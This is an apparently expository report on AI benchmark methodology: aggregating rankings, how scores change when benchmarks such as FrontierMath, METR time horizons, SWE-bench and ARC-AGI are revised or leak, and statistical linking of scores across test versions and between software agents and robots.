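- The order of A and B depends only on how the tasks rank those two, and not on any other system.
- No single task decides the whole ranking.

With three or more systems, no method satisfies all four conditions. Averaging the ranks breaks the third. Suppose a software agent beats a humanoid on three office tasks and loses to it on two physical ones. The agent's average rank is 1.4 and the humanoid's is 1.6, so the agent wins. Then someone enters a wheeled robot that comes last on the office tasks and second on the physical ones. The agent's average rank worsens to 1.8 and the humanoid's stays at 1.6, so the humanoid now wins, even though neither system's performance has changed.

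| | Three office tasks | Two physical tasks | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 2nd | 1st | 1.6 |
| Software agent | 1st | 3rd | 1.8 |
| Wheeled robot | 3rd | 2nd | 2.6 |

The humanoid now wins, although neither it nor the agent has changed and the new robot is the worst of the three. A domain-general test is prone to this problem because it compares systems that are good at entirely different things.

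Averaging raw scores avoids this dependence on other entrants but makes the ranking depend on each task's scoring scale. An agent that leads by 10 points on an office task and trails by 5 on a physical one is ahead on average. If the evaluators score the physical task out of 300 instead of 100, the 5-point deficit becomes 15 and the agent falls behind.

Arrow's theorem does not establish how often such changes will happen. Zhang and Hardt studied this in existing benchmarks, both those that average scores and those that combine rankings. They measured diversity, which is how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models, and sensitivity to changes that should not matter, such as adding weak models. The more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. This finding is empirical and concerns machine learning models rather than robots, but it suggests that adding varied tasks to cover every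 domain will also make a test's overall ranking less stable.

If one system does better than another on every task, any reasonable method ranks it higher. This does not settle the order of the four models in the OmniaBench table, because none of them beats any of the others in all three settings.

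## What happens to results when the scenarios are replaced?

In OmniaBench, whether GPT-5.6 Sol or GLM-5.2 ranked higher depended on how many scheduling problems the designers had included. Any update to a test can change its mix of problems, so scores can change even if the systems stay the same. Whether old and new scores are still comparable depends mainly on what the designers changed.

| Change | Case | Can old scores be compared with new ones? |
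|---|---|---|
| Correcting faulty scenarios | FrontierMath, version 2 | Yes, after regrading or re-running the old systems |
| Adding harder scenarios | METR's Time Horizon 1.1 | Roughly, but gaps between systems can change a lot |
| Replacing leaked scenarios | SWE-bench Verified | No, because leaks raise the old scores by unknown and unequal amounts |
| Changing what the test measures | ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3 | No, because the scores describe different abilities |

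### Correcting faulty scenarios

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard, mostly unpublished maths problems. The hardest, in Tier 4, are research-level. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems.

Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath on 12 June. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43 of the original 50.

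Errors like these usually lower scores, because a system that reasons correctly gets no credit. In one public problem with a misstated question, several models had correctly answered the question as printed. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of Epoch AI's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. Epoch AI also published second-version scores for some earlier models, and these are the right scores to compare with new results.

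The work needed to update an old score depends on where the error was. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two faulty Tier 4 problems discovered in January 2026. In one, the grading program was wrong, so Epoch AI could regrade its stored answers. In the other, the question itself was wrong, so Epoch AI had to give the corrected question to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4.

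Each of these problems was worth about two percentage points. The five entries that gained from the regrading were all versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 or GPT-5.2. Faulty hard problems can therefore hide a difference between strong and weak systems, since a weak system would have failed them anyway.

Epoch AI had also changed the test conditions without changing any of the problems. In November 2025, it raised the limit on how much text models could work with tenfold, because more of them were reaching it, and re-ran a selection of recent strong models. Models that it did not re-run kept their scores from the lower limit.

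### Adding harder scenarios

METR, a nonprofit that measures how much AI agents can do on their own, needed longer tasks to test the best models. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. METR fits the same kind of S-shaped curve that Zhou and colleagues used to each model's results, taking the logarithm of the task's length as the level of demand.

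METR first estimated the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper error bound of up to 21 hours. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* quotes a statement in which METR said it did not believe the upper figure and attributed it to a shortage of long tasks.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper limit for Opus 4.5's time horizon fell to about 12 hours. The table gives the horizons of four models in minutes.

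| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Opus 4.5's horizon was 34 times GPT-4's on the old version and 89 times on the new one, even though the change in Opus 4.5's own score looks small. On the new version, Opus 4.5's horizon is 1.5 times GPT-5's, but comparing its new score with GPT-5's old one would make it seem more than twice as long.

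METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available. None of the 14 was from before 2023, so METR says it cannot directly compare growth rates between the versions over the whole period. It also thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and accepts "this slight change in the quantity being estimated" in exchange for a better test.

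Estimated progress was also faster on the new version. For models since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 131 days, compared with every 165 days on the old version. *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary, called the faster estimates the most relevant news in the update and contrasted a current pace of about tenfold growth a year with METR's older estimate of a doubling every seven months. Most of that difference comes from starting the count in 2024 instead of 2019, not from the new tasks, because the old tasks already gave a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024, or about tenfold growth a year.

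When METR added the new tasks, it also removed 15, revised 53 and switched to different testing software. With the old tasks and the new software, Opus 4.5's horizon was 270 minutes, so the new tasks may have added 50 minutes instead of 31. METR attributes only a small share of the changes to the software, and differences of this size could be noise. Still, results are much easier to explain when a designer makes one change at a time.

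METR's results changed again in March 2026, although the tasks stayed the same. The calculation had penalized steep curves, which made the curves too shallow and, for the strongest models, moved the 50% point to a longer task length. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the fix cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to just under 12. METR could correct every model from stored results, so the new figures are comparable with each other, but any figure copied before March, including the 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, came from the old calculation.

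A model's horizon can also fall when its results on easy tasks improve. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect ones, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to fit failures on short tasks and became steeper. Replacing a few faulty easy tasks might therefore lower a strong model's score even though the model succeeds more often.

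METR rightly charts the two versions separately. Extending a task set also helps only briefly when models are improving quickly. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the expanded set nearly saturated, and by May METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### Replacing leaked scenarios

The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from public software projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check its solution. Experts working with OpenAI reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark to produce this set of 500, which came out in August 2024.

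OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%), such as a test that required a function name the description never mentioned. If those problems are impossible without inside knowledge, a system without that knowledge can score at most about 84% on the full set. The best published score was 80.9%, so there was little room for real progress.

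The designers could have corrected these flaws, but the audit also found that problems and their solutions had leaked to the models. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about the problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced details of the description and the exact fix. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also reproduced fixes from memory, and GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

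Recalculating the scores can correct for a wrong answer key, but not for a leak. Suppose two models can each solve 60% of unseen problems. If one remembers the repairs for 10% of the test and the other for 40%, they score 64% and 76%. Nobody knows how much of the test each model remembers, so nobody can work back to 60%.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, advised other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a separate set of longer tasks. The best success rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it reported that one review judged 27% of the tasks broken and a second review judged 34% broken, and it withdrew its recommendation.

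The two best scores, 80.9% and 80.3%, are nearly equal, but they come from different tasks with different faults. Some of these faults also raise scores. If every broken task had rejected correct work, no model could have scored more than about 73% on SWE-bench Pro. Some of its tests check too little and accept incomplete repairs, and models may also have guessed or remembered what other tests required.

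OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so an audit by an outside organisation would be more convincing, although OpenAI did report leaks in its own model.

Keeping scenarios private reduces the risk of leaks, but someone usually has access. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Designers can also compare a system's results on public and private scenarios. A gap between the two is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove a leak. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and without them, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR found no sign of memorised answers, however, and Anthropic said it had not trained on the tasks. Nearly all of the drop came from five research tasks that seem to suit the model.

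### Changing what the test measures

The three versions of ARC-AGI use the same style of coloured grid but set different tasks. In ARC-AGI-1, a system sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is mostly an extension of this, with the same format but harder rules, such as several that interact or one that depends on context.

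ARC-AGI-1 tests whether a system can find a rule in examples, and its score is the share of puzzles solved. ARC-AGI-3 tests how a system explores an unfamiliar game, and its score measures efficiency. ARC Prize reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 with the official harness. The same model took both tests, so the lower score does not show a decline in its abilities. Even two ARC-AGI-3 scores may not be comparable if they come from different harnesses, as GPT-6 Astra's did.

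ARC Prize gave its new test a new number. In a test with replaceable scenarios, such as GROW-AI, the criterion keeps its name when the scenarios change, so a similar change could go unnoticed. For example, if the system was told about the obstacle in last year's replanning scenario but has to notice it in this year's, the test now also measures perception, even though its description is the same.

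A composite index can combine all of these changes in one number. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and 53 on version 4.3. Changing a single component could cause a drop this large. If an index averages ten tests, and its designers replace one on which a model scores 95 with one on which it scores 15, the model's overall score falls by eight points. A new model that scored 57 on version 4.3 would be four points ahead of Astra, but it would look four points behind to a reader who remembered Astra's old score.

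### Four ways to write new scenarios

Designers can get new scenarios by collecting them from users, generating them from documents, varying an existing task or asking a judge to invent them. The table rates each method on freshness (how unlikely it is that a system or its developer has prepared for the scenario) and repeatability (how easily someone could give another system an equivalent test later).

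| Method | Example | Freshness | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting user cases | LiveAgentBench | High, while collection continues | High within one release, uncertain between releases |
| Generating scenarios for each domain | TestAgent | Medium to high | Low to medium |
| Varying parameters within set ranges | VABAR | High for details, low for kinds of task | High in the same simulator |
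| Letting a judge devise the task | Turing-AGI test | Very high | Low |

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) built *LiveAgentBench* from questions that people had asked on forums, social media and video sites. They kept 1,112 cases that needed at least one tool and that a simple search could not answer. From these they developed 374 tasks in 104 everyday scenarios, using a process designed so they could keep adding more. The best product they tested, the agent Manus, solved 35% of the tasks, while people solved 69%.

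Most real questions have no single right answer, so annotators rewrote them to have short answers that would not change over time. This makes scoring easy to repeat but removes some of the open-endedness that made the questions realistic. Websites can also change or fail. One agent framework could not run about 12% of the tasks because of technical instability. The main difficulty between releases is keeping the tasks equally hard. Li and colleagues classify difficulty by the number of steps and tools, but one five-step task can be much harder than another.

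*TestAgent* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that generates the test automatically from a field's own documents. A user supplies material such as medical reference texts and chooses a topic, and a language model then writes questions and criteria in two stages. For questions about diseases, the general criteria include a description and the causes, and the model fills in the details for a particular condition, such as allergic shock. The score is the share of criteria that an answer meets, so an answer that meets five of eight gets 0.625.

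This is close to what a test with replaceable scenarios needs, because the general criteria stay fixed while the questions change. But TestAgent also adapts its follow-up questions to each system's answers. A second program, trained by trial and error, chooses whether to ask for more information or challenge the previous answer, so two systems that answer the first question differently will then take different tests. Another weakness is that DeepSeek-V3 wrote the questions and graded the answers but was also one of the models being tested. It may have given higher scores to answers like its own.

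For robots, varying a known task is often more practical. *VABAR* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines six jobs for simulated robot arms, including meshing gears and plugging in a cable. For each job, it lists what may change, such as the position of the socket, and by how much. Every version has to remain the same job, be physically possible, stay within the robot's reach and require the same basic skills. *VABAR* also records the random seeds, the numbers that determine which variation appears, so that other researchers can recreate the trials. It recommends a new version number whenever the range of variation widens. Tugui's planned pattern scenarios for GROW-AI would benefit from rules like these.

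A developer can prepare for the published ranges, although memorising one layout would not help much. More surprisingly, a score can depend heavily on the simulator. Xie and colleagues ran the same human-written robot programs in two simulators, Newton and Isaac Lab-Arena, which differed in lighting, textures, objects and the simulated robot. The table gives the success rates.

| Task | Easier level, Newton | Easier level, Arena | Harder level, Newton | Harder level, Arena |
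|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool sorting | 47.1 | 20.0 | 33.7 | – |
| Tool hanging | 86.7 | 67.5 | 81.7 | 50.0 |
| Gear meshing | 100.0 | 87.5 | 90.0 | 80.0 |
| Syringe packing | 87.0 | 52.5 | 63.0 | 40.0 |
| Cable insertion | 86.7 | 97.5 | 30.0 | 17.5 |
| Cable routing | 46.7 | 50.0 | 46.7 | 5.0 |

The robots ran the same programs, so changed instructions can't explain these differences. At the harder level, success at cable routing fell from 46.7% to 5% between simulators, far more than chance would explain with about 30 trials. No fixed correction would work here either, because the easier cable insertion went better in the second simulator. Moving to harder variations can have as large an effect. In Newton, success at cable insertion fell from 86.7% to 30%, which would look like a loss of ability if the designers had not labelled the difficulty levels.

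*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) proposes a Turing-AGI test whose scenario is not written until the day of the test. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and the founder of DeepLearning.AI, argues that developers tune their models to published tests, at least indirectly, and that any fixed test covers only a narrow part of intelligence. A judge designs several days of work that a remote employee could do through a computer, such as training as a call centre operator and then taking calls. The system passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person.

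Comparing each system with a person who does the same job partly corrects for differences in difficulty, since a harder job is harder for both. But one skilled person may be much better than another, and the design excludes systems that cannot work through a computer, such as welding arms.

The result also depends heavily on which job the judge chooses. Suppose one system could match a skilled person in 60% of the jobs that judges might invent, and another in 40%. If each system has one session with a different judge, the stronger one passes and the weaker one fails only 36% of the time, and the reverse happens 16% of the time. With ten sessions each, the stronger system passes more than the weaker one about 76% of the time, but each of the 20 sessions would take several days.

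## How can scores from different versions be put on one scale?

In Andrew Ng's Turing-AGI test, systems that face different judges have only the pass mark in common, so one of them may have had an easier test. School examiners have a similar problem because they write new questions every year but want marks to mean the same from year to year. They use linking, which relates scores on one version of a test to scores on another and depends on some overlap between the versions.

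The two versions can overlap by sharing scenarios, which are called anchors. Because an anchor is the same in both versions, a difference between two systems' results on it reflects the systems, as long as the conditions are the same and neither system has practised it.

The overlap can also be in the test-takers. Suppose ten systems take both versions in full. They average 50 on version 1, with a standard deviation of 10, and 40 on version 2, with a standard deviation of 15. A simple link matches scores that are the same number of standard deviations above or below average. A score of 60 on version 1 is one standard deviation above average, so it corresponds to 55 on version 2. The maintainers can then convert the score of an eleventh system that took only version 1.

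A third approach is to model the difficulty of every scenario and the ability of every system together. This can work when each system has taken a different selection of scenarios, but the selections still need some overlap.

### An example with thirty anchors

In an invented example, System A passes 60 of the 100 scenarios in version 1 of a replanning test. For version 2, the maintainers keep 30 scenarios as anchors and replace the other 70. System B then scores 55% on version 2, so it appears to be worse than System A.

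A had passed 18 of the 30 anchors. The maintainers run it on the 70 new scenarios, and it passes 28.

| | 30 anchors | 70 new scenarios | Version 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 18 (60%) | 28 (40%) | 46% |
| System B | 21 (70%) | 34 (49%) | 55% |

B is therefore nine points ahead of A on the same test. The headline score fell from 60% to 55% because the new scenarios are harder. But with only 100 scenarios, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 14 points if the two systems' results are independent, so B's lead could still be due to chance.

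Now suppose the anchors were public and B's developer had trained it on them. B's 55% would be too high by an unknown amount, but B would probably still be ahead, because it also leads 49% to 40% on the new scenarios. B would fall behind A only if more than nine of its 21 anchor passes were due to the training.

The training would matter much more if A's developer had withdrawn A before anyone could run it on the new scenarios. The maintainers would then have to estimate A's score from B's results. B scores 21 points lower on the new scenarios than on the anchors, so they would expect A to score about 39% on the new scenarios and 45% overall, ten points behind B.

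But perhaps B would have passed only 15 anchors, or 50%, without the training. B scores 49% on the new scenarios, so they would be barely harder than the anchors. A's estimated score would then rise to 59% and B's would fall to 49%, putting A ten points ahead. Training on anchors therefore inflates the new system's score and makes the new scenarios look too hard, which lowers the estimates for every old system.

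Anchors also have to resemble the rest of the test. If all 30 involve blocked paths and many of the new scenarios involve broken tools, scores on the anchors are weak evidence of how the old systems would handle a broken tool.

### When are linked scores interchangeable?

Equating, the strictest form of linking, makes scores on two versions interchangeable. The psychometricians Neil Dorans and Paul Holland (2000) give five conditions for it in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, and a domain-general test could easily violate any of them.

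| Condition | What it requires | How a new version could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Both versions measure the same ability | Version 1 tells the system about the obstacle, and version 2 makes it notice the obstacle |
| Equal reliability | Both versions are equally precise | Version 1 uses 200 trials in a simulator, and version 2 uses 20 on hardware |
| Symmetry | Converting a score to the other version and back returns the original score | The maintainers use a prediction formula as if it were a conversion |
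| Equity | No system has a reason to prefer either version | A weak robot has a better chance of a lucky pass with 20 trials than with 200 |
| Same link in every group | Agents and robots need the same conversion | Darker rooms in version 2 affect only the robots |

Symmetry rules out ordinary statistical prediction. Suppose the ten systems' scores on the two versions have a correlation of 0.8. The best linear prediction for a system that scored 60 on version 1 is then 52 on version 2, because exceptional results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Predicting back from 52 gives about 56 on version 1, so converting the score to version 2 and back lowers it by about four points.

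Breaking the last condition can make a link unfair even if it is right on average. If agents lose 10 points between versions and robots lose 25, a link based on equal numbers of each subtracts 17.5 points from every old score. An old agent and an old robot that both scored 60 would each get 42.5, although the agent would have scored 50 on the new version and the robot 35.

Equity is the hardest condition to meet. The psychometrician Frederic Lord showed in 1980 that it holds exactly only if both versions measure without error or are so alike that their scores don't need converting. In practice, equating is therefore an approximation, and its errors need to be small enough for the decision someone wants to make.

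### Modelling the difficulty of each scenario

Federiakin points out that a simple average treats all scenarios as equally hard. This does less harm when every system takes the same scenarios, but when the scenarios differ, a system that gets half marks on hard ones looks no better than one that gets half marks on easy ones. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, accounts for differences in difficulty. Dhar and colleagues used three of these models in their study of translated questions.

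| Model | Chance of success | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| One-parameter | 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))) | The system's ability θ and the item's difficulty b |
| Two-parameter | 1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − b))) | Also s, how sharply the item separates strong systems from weak ones |
| Three-parameter | g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−s(θ − b))) | Also g, the chance that a system with almost no ability succeeds |

The one-parameter model can be used to check the invented example for signs of training on the anchors. For simplicity, assume that all the anchors are equally hard and that all the new scenarios are equally hard as one another. A passed 60% of the anchors, so its ability is 0.41 units above their difficulty. It passed 40% of the new scenarios, so its ability is 0.41 units below theirs. The new scenarios are therefore about 0.81 units harder than the anchors. B passed 70% of the anchors, so its ability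 is 0.85 units above their difficulty. That should put it 0.04 units above the difficulty of the new scenarios, and B should pass about 51% of them.

B passed 49% of the new scenarios, which gives no sign of a leak, although a small leak could easily go undetected with 30 anchors. If B had passed 90% of the anchors, the model would have predicted 80% on the new scenarios, and 49% would have been a good reason to investigate.

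More detailed statistical models are not necessarily better for linking. Dhar and colleagues halved their tests, using each model to choose the most informative questions. On general knowledge, the shorter test based only on difficulty ranked unseen systems almost exactly as the full test did, with a median rank correlation of 1.00. The correlation fell to 0.69 when they used all three properties. For maths, the two correlations were much closer, at 0.97 and 0.95. A maintainer with results from only a few systems should probably start with the simplest model.

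Their results also suggest looking for stable anchors among questions on science and medicine, which kept their order of difficulty across languages better than questions on other subjects, such as business and the humanities (0.65 against 0.56, where 1 means the same order in every language). But anchors taken only from science would be less representative of the whole test.

### Joining benchmarks that few models share

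In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho and colleagues apply a similar formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the capability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The data are 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs.

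The method can estimate a model's score on a benchmark it hasn't taken if other models' results link that benchmark to one it has. Suppose model A takes an easy benchmark and a medium one, model B takes the medium one and a hard one, and all three benchmarks have a slope of 1. Model A scores 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the medium one, so its ability is one unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the medium one's. The medium benchmark is therefore two units harder than the easy one. If model B scores 73% on the medium benchmark and 27% on the hard one, the hard one is two units harder again. Model A should then score about 5% on the hard benchmark, even though no model has taken both the easy and hard ones.

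The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. The predicted scores stay the same if we add the same number to every C and D, or if we multiply every C and D by the same number and divide every slope by it. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older language benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

The model explains an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. It was fitted to these scores, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. A stronger test used METR's time horizons, which were not part of the fit. Ho and colleagues related capability to the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the AI models and tested the relationship on the rest. It explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data.

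The method has weaknesses that matter for new versions:

- Most models score near zero on the newest benchmarks, where the curve is almost flat. Ho and colleagues therefore think that the method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.
- Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, although the questions are the same.
- Many of the scores come from outside sources that used different harnesses.
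- One number cannot describe a specialist, such as the Claude models that are strong at coding but weak at vision.

Detecting a change of pace is also harder than estimating a long-term trend. In simulations with realistic noise, the method detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months when all models sped up. But in simulations where the pace stayed constant, it gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average.

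### Why old scores keep moving

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this approach and is regularly updated. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes a version with 41 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index now uses Bayesian modelling, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. It includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information.

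A benchmark's slope affects which models it can distinguish. Epoch AI compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI separates these two models much better, but WeirdML remains useful over a wider range of ECI scores.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives scores from an edition with models up to December 2025. A later Epoch AI table includes models from August 2026, and several of the older models' scores changed in it.

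| Model | Earlier edition | Later edition | 90% interval in later edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 84.9 | 90.7 | 66.6 to 100.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | 130.0 | None |
| o1 | 142.3 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.0 | None |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 | 151.7 to 155.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |

The 0.4-point rise in the score of OpenAI's o1 between editions does not mean the model improved. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the company fits all the data together, so a model's score can shift even if nobody has tested that model again. New results for other models may show that a benchmark is harder than it seemed, which raises the estimates for models that did well on it. Adding new benchmarks can also shift scores. *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) announced 13 additions to Epoch AI's benchmark collection, seven of which feed into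 the index.

The change in o1's score is small compared with its interval, which is 2.8 points wide. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro changed places, but their intervals overlapped in both editions, so neither order is strong evidence that one model is better. Models are best compared within one edition, because subtracting an old score from a new one mixes real differences with changes in the scale.

The scores of GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet look perfectly stable only because the scale is defined by fixing them at 150 and 130. If new results made GPT-5 look weaker, its score would stay at 150 and other models' scores would change instead.

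Epoch AI says a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that, as with IQ, the modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals. In a logistic model with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 88% are equal steps on the scale by definition. Another curve could rank the models in the same order but space them differently. The index can still be useful for ranking models, but the objection weakens claims about how much faster progress has become.

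Two indexes are not necessarily comparable just because they use the same method. According to a third-party page titled Epoch AI, Anthropic has its own version of the ECI with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Too little of its data overlaps with the public data for scores from the two versions to be directly comparable.

### From a chat model to a factory robot

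A chat model and a scripted factory robot cannot take the same scenarios, and no third system has taken both of their tests. In the formula that Ho and colleagues use, a maintainer could then add 50 points to every robot and every robot test without making any prediction less accurate. The data would therefore fit equally well whether the robots were far ahead of the chat models or far behind them.

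Software might still produce a ranking. Ho and colleagues include a small penalty that favours estimates close to zero, and such a penalty could give the robots definite scores without any evidence of how they compare with chat models. A Bayesian version should at least give the robots very wide intervals.

A language model could provide the missing overlap, because it can work both as a software agent and as a robot's planner. GPT-6 Astra worked as a planner in RobotAgentBench. This is the most promising link between software agents and robots, but it depends heavily on the robot's body.

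Suppose a model scores 70% on the agent version of a replanning test and 40% when it plans for a robot. The maintainers conclude that the physical version is 30 points harder, so they add 30 points to every robot's score. A second robot, which has its own controller and scored 50%, gets 80 and ranks above the model. Then the first robot gets a better gripper, and its score rises to 60%. The physical version now seems only 10 points harder, so the second robot's converted score drops to 60, below the model's, even though only the first robot has changed.

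The link therefore counts one robot's problems with grip, balance and reaction time as part of the physical test's difficulty. It also assumes the model plans equally well in both roles, though the two harnesses may give it different information and memory. A scripted arm can join the scale only by doing the same physical tasks as the linking robot, which adds another step to the chain and another source of error.

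The choice of language model matters too. Epoch AI rates Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol almost equally, with ECIs of 161.6 and 161.1. But when Diao and colleagues had them control a simulated arm in LIBERO-Agent, Opus 5 completed 80% of the perception tasks and Sol 10%. If the robot test had the same slope as ARC-AGI (0.21), its difficulty would be about 155 based on Opus 5's result and about 171.5 based on Sol's. That 16.5-point gap is most of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Both figures are rough because there were only ten tasks, but a link based on one model could be very wrong.

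Using many language models would reduce the influence of any one of them, but they would all still depend on the robot. Maintainers could repeat the link with several robot bodies and see how much the conversion changes. If it changes by 20 points, they should not publish a single converted score.

People could also be the common test-takers, since a person can answer a written question, use software and carry a tray. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* places humans and AI models on the same scale, but calls this "arguably quite objectionable". Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so no single order of difficulty suits both. The article therefore tries a version with four separate abilities. The problem would probably be worse with robots, because picking up a cup is easy for people but hard for robots.

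Linking agents' scores to robots' scores also does not establish that replanning is the same ability in both, a condition Ye and colleagues call construct equivalence.

### The American attempt to link school tests

American officials once hoped to link tests that were far more alike than these. In the late 1990s, the Clinton administration proposed new national tests in reading and maths. Congress asked the National Research Council whether a common scale for existing state and commercial tests could be used instead. That scale would have let parents compare a child's result with results from other states and with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey of what students know.

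The council's report, *Uncommon Measures* (1999), concluded that it was not feasible to create a single scale for the full range of tests, or to report individual students' results from all of those tests on the NAEP scale. A link between two particular tests might work under limited conditions, but what people could conclude from it would depend on the tests' content, format, margins of error and uses, and on the consequences of the results.

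Consequences matter because they change how people prepare for a test. If schools lose money over poor results on one test, teachers may concentrate on its questions, and its scores can rise while scores on the other test stay the same. A link made between the two tests' scores before that change would then be wrong.

The report does not prove that linking AI systems' scores is impossible. Evaluators can run a language model on thousands of tasks without fatigue affecting the results, and they can often rerun an old model unchanged, whereas a ten-year-old has changed since last year's test. But the American tests were for students of similar ages and covered similar school subjects. A maintainer who wants to link scores for chat models to scores for welding arms has much less overlap to work with and should have to provide much better evidence.

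### What to publish with a new version

Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* criticises benchmark designers for often building tests without any formal idea of calibration. Maintainers could avoid some of the resulting confusion by publishing a few things with each update.

The first is a version label that always appears next to the score. The label should change whenever the scenarios, interface, harness, scoring or statistical method changes. The release notes should list what changed and how many scenarios stayed the same. Charts should not connect scores from different versions with a line unless a link between the versions supports it.

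Maintainers should also re-run old systems, including weak and strong ones and several of each kind. Suppose the change in score from version 1 to version 2 varies between systems with a standard deviation of 10 points. Re-running five systems would then estimate the average change with a standard error of about 4.5 points, and re-running 20 would reduce this to about 2.2. Agents and robots need separate estimates until the maintainers have shown that the same link between versions works for both. Developers withdraw models, so likely candidates for re-running are worth testing on new scenarios early. For robots, the maintainers might need to keep a reference machine in good condition, because wear could lower its scores and make the new version seem harder than it is.

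Some anchors should stay secret, and the maintainers should publish how many there are, how often they have used them and who has seen them. Secrecy is difficult with a commercial model that runs on its developer's computers, because every scenario has to be sent to those computers. In a robot test, the developer's engineers may be in the room and see the scenarios. Maintainers can limit the damage by using each secret anchor rarely and replacing only a few at a time, so that consecutive versions still share anchors.

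Finally, the error bars should include uncertainty in the link as well as in the score. In the invented example, suppose a third system, C, passed half of version 1 and 15 of the 30 anchors before its developer withdrew it. The one-parameter model can estimate C's version 2 score from the average change in difficulty for A and B.

| System | Version 1 | Version 2 | Source of version 2 score | 95% margin of error |
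|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 46% | Anchor results plus a run on the new scenarios | ±10 points |
| B | Not tested | 55% | Full test | ±10 points |
| C | 50% | 36% | Estimate from the anchors | ±18 points |

C's margin is almost twice as wide because there are no results for C on the 70 new scenarios. Even ±18 is probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the new scenarios are harder for C by the same amount as for A and B. A leaderboard should label C's 36% as "estimated", because presenting it like the other two scores would hide this extra uncertainty.
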